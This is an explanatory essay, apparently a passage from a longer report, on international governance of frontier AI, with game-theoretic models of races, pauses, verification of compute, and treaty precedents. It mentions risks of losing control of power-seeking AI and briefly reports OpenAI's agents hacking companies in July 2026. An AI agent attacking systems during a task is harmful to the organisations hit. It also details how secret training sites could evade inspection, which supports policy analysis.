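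They can help defenders as well. An NCSC assessment of threats up to 2027 judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, recommends that defenders use AI to check their own code for flaws before deploying it. Some developers already fix flaws in large numbers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month.

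Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and 10 per cent succeed, causing ten breaches. If the least careful developer then releases open models that triple the number of attempts, but better defences cut the success rate to 2 per cent, the number of breaches falls to six.

Openness works best when a defence is quick, cheap and easy to copy. One team can repair a flaw in a widely used program and send the repair to millions of users. Protection against a new disease is much slower, because people have to develop, manufacture and administer a vaccine. Reducing the share of attacks that succeed also offers little reassurance if a single success could kill millions. The argument for openness is therefore much stronger for ordinary software than for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

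David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Developers can help defenders by giving them early access to a model, but the benefit depends on how quickly defenders update their systems. If open models match that model four months later, an organisation that installs fixes within those four months is ready in time, while one that updates once a year could remain exposed for another eight months.

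## Do national rules suffice, or are international ones needed?

A country can install security fixes faster without any other country's agreement. Governments can take many other precautions on their own too, so the fact that AI risks cross borders does not by itself show that they need international rules. The argument for such rules has more steps:

1. Some failures of frontier AI would do serious harm outside the country where they began.
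2. Each government counts only part of that harm, because much of it falls on people in other countries.
3. A state that restrains its own developers loses ground to rivals, so it restrains them less than it otherwise would.
4. One state's laws do not bind developers in another.
5. A rule that binds all the states that matter can therefore leave each of them better off than separate national rules would.

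The premise about law is the most secure. A government has no authority over a model that a foreign company trains and uses at home, though it can set conditions for anyone who sells a model in its market and can restrict exports of AI chips.

The premise about harm is better supported for some kinds of harm than for others. Criminals already use models from one country to attack victims in another. A global catastrophe is more speculative. Rendall and colleagues, who take that danger very seriously, quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is "hard to be extremely confident" either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

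Governments give most weight to their own people, but this matters less as the potential harm grows. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by one percentage point. On average it would save about 8.3 million lives, about 340,000 of them American. At about $13 million per life, the value the US Department of Transportation used in 2023 to judge safety rules, the American lives alone would be worth about $4.4 trillion. A US government that ignored everyone else would still have good reason to take the precaution, provided it worked.

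For catastrophes, the argument therefore rests mostly on competition, because a precaution may not work if rivals don't take it. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks the race with China largely explains why the US government has not regulated the race among its companies, and he calls an agreement with China a necessary condition for controlling it, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). "Necessary" is too strong, since California and the European Union both passed AI laws without such an agreement. But neither law delays model releases for long, and Ferguson's claim is more plausible for a law that would delay the leading companies by many months.

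A joint rule can leave everyone better off, but only if states value the extra safety more than the progress they give up, and only if they keep the rule once they have agreed to it. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Steven Koonin argues that restraint is hard to sustain politically because AI has so many beneficial uses. He recommends shaping AI development and strengthening resilience instead of trying to prevent progress.

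### Can the leading country act alone?

The United States would need an international rule less if it could slow frontier AI development alone, and it is better placed to do so than any other country. In May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's database of large AI computing clusters. China had about 15 per cent, and no other country had a share close to either. The database covers perhaps only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and the shares may have changed since.

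However, a lead allows only a limited delay. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 14 months, during which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up after seven months. Either way, safety researchers gain seven months, whereas a common rule in Gan's model gave them 51 extra months. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depended heavily on American models or chips, and shorter if they stole American model weights.

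Some people conclude that the United States should lengthen its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

- Developers could build AGI soon.
- A state that controlled AGI before its rivals did would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate every other state.
- Each country's security would depend on which state gained that advantage.
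- Some rival is already racing or probably will.

If all four are true, a democracy that holds back risks letting an authoritarian government make its rule permanent and perhaps extend it across the world. Supporters of racing add that safety research can keep up during a race, because researchers need to study advanced models and can also use them as assistants.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in June 2024. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He accepts that international rules will be needed, but wants the United States to secure its lead first.

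Rendall and colleagues answer that a race brings the dangers of losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. The colleagues include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the replies in the two papers overlap.

An American victory is uncertain, partly because a rival can steal technology it could not build itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three.

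The danger of war is harder to judge. A state that feared permanent domination might attack its rival's data centres, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also increase the danger posed by a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

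Racing also weakens the argument that safety research benefits from advanced models. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next arrives. Even perfect control over AI systems would not stop a government from misusing them or a rival from going to war.

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. This is a strong objection to relying on a lead, although a government's priorities can change, especially after a serious accident.

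These replies do not show that a state should hold back if its rival is certain to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet and point out that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is reasonable evidence about the present, but it reveals little about what either government would do if it thought AGI was a year away.

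### What would make restraint worthwhile

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the case for racing into a case for restraint in three steps. The table gives one state's payoffs at each step.

| Step | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
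| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. The numbers indicate only which outcomes a state prefers, but the final change matters a great deal, because without it racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 either way, and if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Someone who doubts that the United States and China would cooperate productively can therefore accept the first two changes and still recommend racing.

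An example with probabilities shows more precisely what has to be true. Two evenly matched states each choose whether to race.

- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If one races, it gains W from winning and the other loses L.
- If both race, each has an even chance of winning.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. A catastrophe replaces any gain or loss from the race and costs each state 200.

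With W = 40 and L = 60, a state that races alone expects 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16. The full table, with State A's payoff first, is:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 0, 0 | −74, 16 |
| **State A races** | 16, −74 | −48, −48 |

Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect to lose 48. Now suppose that winning is worth only 10, perhaps because the loser would soon catch up:

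| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 0, 0 | −74, −11 |
| **State A races** | −11, −74 | −60, −60 |

Restraint is now an equilibrium, because a state that races alone expects to lose 11. So is a race, because a state whose rival is racing does better by joining in. If p is the chance of catastrophe when one state races, and C is its cost, mutual restraint is stable when

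(1 − p) × W < p × C

With these numbers, restraint is an equilibrium only if W is below about 22. A greater danger has the same effect as a smaller prize. If the chances of catastrophe double to 20 and 40 per cent, restraint is an equilibrium even when W is 40.

The harm from losing, L, determines how much the states must trust each other, even though it does not appear in this condition. When W is 10 and L is 60, a state should hold back only if it is more than 56 per cent sure that its rival will too. This threshold rises to 76 per cent if L is 100. If L is 30, the state does slightly better by holding back even when its rival races.

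People who expect AGI to bring overwhelming power will choose a large W, which favours racing. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous, because they imply greater risks of war between great powers, loss of control of AI and damage to liberal democracy. Anyone who raises W for this reason should therefore raise p or C. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

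### AI as an ordinary technology

Many sceptics of international rules reject the picture of a race to a decisive prize. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Electric motors had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important work for similar reasons, which would give existing institutions time to adapt.

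Those who think national rules suffice accept that companies can race to the bottom on safety. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners did so because they could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. Regulation and liability made the companies pay, and the races ended. Self-driving cars suggest that care can even be an advantage. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of its more aggressive competitor Cruise, which lost its licence.

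Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have less reason to race in this way because accidents from careless use of AI mostly harm people nearby. They compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, whose accidents would have harmed their own citizens first. If a hospital adopts an unreliable diagnostic system, its own patients suffer, and its own government has a strong reason to step in.

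Governments may also have selfish reasons to manage larger risks. A RAND paper describes national competition in AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks, because accidents and misuse reduce the benefits a country keeps. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build up its resilience and defences against AI-enabled military threats. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to limit its pace, so the United States could pursue it without an international agreement.

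This case for national rules is convincing for most everyday uses of AI, but weaker for harms that do not depend on anyone adopting a product. Slow adoption did not protect the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis and treat deliberate misuse separately. In a follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they acknowledge that attackers can put AI to use without waiting for a whole organisation to adapt to it.

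To limit misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on AI models. Hospitals, schools and power companies can strengthen their computer systems, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work whichever country a model came from. Attempts to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities depend on a single barrier, which a cheaper way to train models could break. They add that such restrictions gain little time, because open models soon catch up.

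That last point is a good objection to relying on restrictions, but it also shows that capabilities cross borders quickly, which is a premise of the case for international rules. They write in their original essay that international cooperation "must also play an important role". The dispute is therefore more about whether states need to limit AI development itself than about whether they should cooperate.

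Much depends on whether AI progress stays gradual. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there was a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they report that AI agents failed their first tests of open-ended research, and they expect people and organisations to remain the main limit on how fast society changes. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a reason to doubt that progress will stay gradual, but it is not yet evidence that the wider economy will change as quickly.

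### Who would have to take part

Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable models, so these two governments could do a great deal without a world treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a deal among all major powers, centred on a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one.

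Two governments might not even need a formal agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and within days the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts, without a treaty. A state can also share safety knowledge without asking for anything in return, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

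Rival states could also restrain each other without an international institution. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could lead to war if governments misread each other's intentions, and that it would stop working once developers no longer needed large data centres.

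Informal restraint is most plausible while few actors matter and each can see what the others are doing. Other dangers involve more states:

| Danger | States that could limit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A race to automate AI research or build superintelligence | The United States and China | Others may catch up |
| New frontier projects in other countries | Those two, with the states that make advanced chips and chip-making machines or host large data centres | Developers may come to need fewer chips |
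| Theft of frontier weights | The states where leading developers keep them | One successful theft may be enough |
| Open release of dangerous models | Every state whose developers can build one | The group grows as training becomes cheaper |
| Criminal use of models already in circulation | Nearly all states | Criminals can operate from whichever state enforces the law least |

A few smaller states are unusually important because of their role in the chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. If the United States and China worked with the Netherlands, Taiwan and a few other suppliers, they could make it very hard for anyone else to train a frontier model.

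Their control would weaken with time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that as algorithms and chips improve, smaller developers can gradually achieve capabilities that once required enormous resources. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes a warning that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million five years from now, which thousands of companies and every government could afford. Interest is already widespread. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though most had far too few resources to succeed.

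The number of states that must join therefore depends partly on what AGI would do. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive capabilities. A handful of nuclear powers could negotiate over the nuclear balance. If the main danger is that small groups could make biological weapons, an agreement between two or three states would only give other states time to prepare.

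States may also have to comply with an agreement they haven't joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that takes this approach. Its signatories would promise not to build superintelligence and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders who tried. According to MIRI's *Summary*, those measures could include sanctions and, if other methods failed, limited cyber or military attacks on the outsiders' facilities. A few powerful states could start such a regime, but it would succeed only if every other state capable of building superintelligence joined, gave in to pressure or lost its facilities.

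## How an agreement between rivals could be kept

MIRI's draft treaty threatens outsiders with force, but nobody could readily force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI. An agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep it, given how the other would respond to a breach. States that expect to deal with each other for decades can respond to a breach, unlike the players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

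### What repetition changes

Suppose that two states choose in every period whether to hold back or race. One state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 | 1 |

If they chose only once, both would race and get 1. Now suppose that each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races forever. A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, while a state that keeps the agreement gets 3 every time. Let δ (delta) be the value a state places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

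3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

That assumes the rival discovers the breach after one period. If discovery takes k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them. Write T for the payoff from cheating, R for the payoff when both hold back and P for the payoff when both race. On average, weighted by how much the state values each period, cheating then pays T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ. Keeping the agreement pays R, so the agreement holds if

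δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If k is 4, δ must be at least about 0.84. The next table also shows a case in which the payoff from cheating is 9.

| Periods before discovery | Lowest δ if cheating pays 5 | Lowest δ if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Faster detection therefore lets an agreement survive greater temptation. A state with a δ of 0.9 will resist a payoff from cheating of up to about 5.3 if discovery takes six periods, and up to about 11.5 if it takes two. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that even fairly impatient parties can cooperate if they interact and respond quickly. This is encouraging because inspectors can shorten the delay in detection, while it is hard to change a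 government that cares mainly about the next election.

Verification also protects states that comply. If a false rumour of cheating can set off a permanent race, these states need a way to show that they have kept the agreement.

### When cheating ends the game

The argument above works only if the victim can still punish the cheat. A state that used its secret lead to gain lasting dominance would never face the payoff of 1.

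Suppose that a breach has a probability q of giving the cheat such dominance, worth 10 in every later period, and that otherwise both states go back to racing. Even a state that cares about the future as much as the present keeps the agreement only if

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 ≤ 3

or q ≤ 22 per cent. Above that, no amount of patience helps, because a patient state also values permanent dominance more. The speed of detection now has to be compared with the time a cheat needs to get decisively ahead.

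*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this comparison. A leader and a follower six months behind it both pause, and the follower then considers advancing in secret. The follower gets R if it keeps to the pause, T if it cheats and is not caught in time, and P if the leader catches it in time and they race. On average, the follower does no better by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as before. In Gan's example, T is 3.2, R is 2.5 and P is 1.0, so a 32 per cent chance is enough to deter cheating. This is weak protection, since a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

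At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. This time shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of pausing and 5.7 months after two, because both sides' computing power keeps growing and makes secret research faster. Monitoring therefore has to become more intense to keep the same chance of detecting secret research, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the states gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the first day.

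These dates come from invented payoffs and costs, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for long pauses. Gan applies it to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which calls for a five-year pause. By Gan's reasoning, freezing the stock of chips would help a pause last, because growing computing power shortens the warning.

The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But with Gan's numbers, the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains little by breaking the agreement.

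A threat to restart the race must also be believable. Gan assumes that each state values control of the technology at 4 and, separately, its survival at 1. By his formula, a state that valued survival at more than 3 would rather stay paused than answer a breach by joining a dangerous race, so its threat would not be believable. Fear of disaster would be enough to stop states from cheating in the first place only if they valued survival at more than 8. Between 3 and 8, greater fear of catastrophe makes the agreement harder to keep.

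### What inspectors could check

In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assume some unfavourable conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because a military will not let a rival inspect the software in its drones.

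| What to check | Methods that exist | What needs development | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, physical counts | Tracking from factory to data centre | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, inspections | Ways to monitor military sites without revealing where they are | Small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Security features on some existing chips | Network devices that record what chips do, ways to check a run without copying it | Runs on undeclared chips |
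| Declared tests | Automated tests of a model's abilities | Tests that both sides trust, and a neutral place to run them | Abilities that the tests miss |

Chips are the best place to start checking compliance because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a government cannot prove that it has no second copy.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because a state will not hand its rival the weights or training data of its best model. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this:

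1. Hardware in the data centre produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each piece of data, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it.
2. The state being checked takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. The commitments prove that it has not substituted other data.
3. The other side runs its tests there, using code that both have inspected. Only the verdict leaves the building.

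For a training run, the data would include the training material, the settings and saved copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors could repeat part of the run and check whether they got the same result.

Some leading chips already have the security features needed for the first step. The alternative is to put new devices in the network cables and switches around the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build these in as little as several months, but they leave open how hard installing them everywhere would be. New features inside the chips themselves would take years to spread, and a rival might suspect they were used for spying. The neutral data centre does not exist yet. In 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that government and industry jointly build a fully verifiable data centre and test the technology.

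If a crisis came before more precise verification tools were ready, states could still resort to complete shutdowns. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors can confirm that a monitored facility has been switched off even if they don't trust its software. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others, though it would also cut off everyone who relied on the facility's chips.

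Inspection is risky because the information that reassures a rival can also help it. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack him. The same worry applies to the planned talks between the United States and China, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes as vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, much depended on how long a rival takes to learn of hidden capabilities, and shortening that delay requires letting someone inspect the laboratory.

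### What would escape

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. The neutral data centre is a way to check correctness. Completeness is harder to verify, because no state can open every building in the country to prove that it has no secret project.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a secret project could be. Of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

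Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every such site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The cooling equipment at a 1,000-chip site resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. These figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they call the larger figure difficult to conceal. Their analysis relies on public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

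A hidden site with 10,000 chips would fall far behind in an open race, but during a pause it might be the only project making progress.

Better algorithms make an agreement harder to verify by tracking chips, because they reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model now needs 100,000 chips to train in a reasonable time, at the slow rate 10,000 would be enough after about two years and 1,000 after about four. At the fast rate, the same reductions would take seven months and a little over a year. Because the estimates differ so much, nobody can say how long chip-based verification will remain useful.

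Rules that count only the computing power used in training have further gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a model can become more capable when it computes for longer on each answer, and that distillation can produce a strong model with much less training.

One response is to set a very low limit on how many chips can go unmonitored. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement under which any group of more than 16 H100s would be monitored. Satellites can't find 17 chips in an office, so such a rule would depend on informants and on tracking new chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason to avoid such a rule if possible, which is that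 inspectors would have to bother people who pose little risk. Its approach begins by excluding as many computers as it can that could never support a large training run, though better algorithms shrink that category every year.

### Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Inspectors will miss some breaches, so it helps to give states less reason to cheat. An agreement can do this by giving the state that is behind a share of what the leader develops, which raises R, the payoff from cooperation in the repeated game.

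In *The IAEA Solution*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

An invented example shows why. Coming first is worth 10, and the laggard would win a race with probability q. The laggard's research also yields products worth 1 after costs, whether or not it wins. Accidents in a race leave the leader 2 worse off. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to come first and gives the laggard technology, which leaves the laggard 3 better off and the leader 3 worse off.

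- The laggard gets 3 from the bargain and 10q + 1 from racing, so it accepts if q is at most 20 per cent.
- The leader gets 7 from the bargain and 8 − 10q from racing, so it offers the bargain if q is at least 10 per cent.

A laggard with a 5 per cent chance of winning is not worth compensating for its cooperation, and one with a 40 per cent chance will not accept 3 per cent.

A leader's promise to pay a laggard for holding back may not be credible, even though money seems simpler than sharing technology. While the laggard holds back, its chance of winning a later race shrinks. Once that chance drops below 10 per cent, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain does not require either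 side to monitor the other perfectly.

The idea is hard to apply to AI when the laggard is either close behind or far behind. Chinese developers, seven months behind on Epoch AI's average, may be too close to accept second place. Many other countries are so far behind that the United States has little need to offer them anything in return for restraint, unless it fears accidents there. The technology is also hard to divide because safety and capabilities overlap, as Blomquist and colleagues described. A leader could keep the weights and offer access to its models over the internet, which is safer, but it could then cut the laggard off at any time, making its promise almost as weak as a promise of cash.

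### Market access for certified countries

A second incentive works through trade. In the GovAI white paper *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries, not individual companies, as meeting common standards. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries the chips and other inputs needed to build it. Each government would still regulate its own companies, and inspectors would judge whether it did so properly.

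The threat of losing access to members' markets grows as membership does. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a country 4 and that access to the whole world market is worth 10. If members make up 30 per cent of the market, staying out costs 3, so the country stays out. At 50 per cent, staying out costs 5, so the country joins, which makes membership more attractive to the next one. The game is a stag hunt with a tipping point at 40 per cent, so a few large economies could start the process by joining at the same time.

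The scheme could work well on middle-sized countries that want to export AI services or buy advanced chips. It would put less pressure on China, which already does without much of what the scheme would withhold. To induce China to take part, the United States would have to offer to lift its restrictions, which many in Washington would regard as arming a rival. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a country whose industry is certified could still continue a military programme.

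### Threats against a rival's project

Whereas certification relies on the threat of lost trade, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that no great power would let a rival finish a superintelligence that could threaten its survival, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

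In a repeated game, a decisive lead removes the fear of punishment that keeps a state cooperating. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a rival that can see the lead coming and destroy it restores that fear, without a treaty or trust. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), methods of sabotage could range from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories, and stability would require each side to have both the means of sabotage and a good enough view of the other's work.

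That report's precedents are Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. None involved starting a war with an equal, because Germany was already fighting the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States.

Identifying dangerous projects is a serious problem, because their training runs may look much like those for commercial products. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones. If a state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones, and each attack could lead to retaliation.

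Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leaders on both sides must believe that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. A government that doubts this will test the threat. Because they expect deterrence to be temporary, they think eventual escalation is quite plausible unless the rivals become less threatening to each other in the meantime. They note that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

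Sabotage is a poor substitute for inspection, but the possibility of it might persuade governments to accept inspectors, because a government that can show its AI project is harmless has less reason to fear an attack on it.

### Why strong treaties stay small

Two powers can tailor threats and trades to each other. Agreements among many states have another weakness, which Barrett identified in a 1994 paper on environmental treaties. He found that a self-enforcing treaty can achieve extensive cooperation only when the world would gain little from it. Where the gains are greatest, either few states join or many join a treaty that requires little of them.

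In the earlier example, each of five states gets 40 cents from every dollar that any of them spends on safety. Three of them can form a stable treaty in which each spends a dollar and gets back $1.20. If one left, the other two would get back only 80 cents each and would stop spending, so the state that left would lose its gain of 20 cents. A fourth state would not join, because it gets $1.20 without spending anything if it stays out and would net only 60 cents as a member.

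The size of the treaty is the smallest number of states that can at least break even by acting together. With 40 cents per dollar that number is three, however many states there are in the world:

| States | Return to each state per dollar | Treaty members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 cents | 3 | $3 | $5 |
| 100 | 40 cents | 3 | $117 | $3,900 |
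| 100 | 3 cents | 34 | $68 | $200 |

In the second row, cooperation could bring almost $4,000, and the treaty achieves 3 per cent of that gain. In the third row, where the possible gain is much smaller, the treaty achieves 34 per cent of it.

This seems to contradict the repeated game, in which patient states can sustain full cooperation, but here the threat of punishment is not believable. If one state out of a hundred breaks a demanding agreement, the other 99 can punish it by abandoning the agreement too, but they would lose far more than by overlooking the breach. Negotiators can keep everyone in by asking for less, which makes leaving less tempting. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett wrote that governments had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases to persuade countries to take part, and that it still gave them almost no incentive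 to comply.

The result is less discouraging for a slowdown agreed by the United States and China alone. With two states and a return of 60 cents each, a workable treaty needs both, so it collapses if either leaves. The result is much more discouraging for a worldwide ban on releasing dangerous open models, which dozens of states would have to enforce. An outsider in Barrett's model only enjoys the benefit without contributing, whereas a country that released a dangerous open AI model could undo what the members had achieved.

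### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best evidence that a treaty can escape Barrett's trap. Members banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. A fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries the extra costs of complying, and every UN member state eventually joined.

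The precedent supports the logic of certification, including the use of a reward alongside a threat, but it had advantages that AI lacks. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators, whereas a state that held back frontier AI would have no substitute for what it gave up. The United States also expected to gain from cutting its own use of the chemicals even if others did nothing. Barrett's chapter includes the ozone layer among the relatively easy cases.

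Verification was also easier because banned emissions could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The breach took about six years to discover, but it did little damage because a few years of extra emissions give nobody power over anyone else. A secret AI project leaves no such trace in the air, and taking six years to discover one would be far too long.

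### Technology for restraint in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's bargain has the same form as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. President Kennedy had feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, and today nine do.

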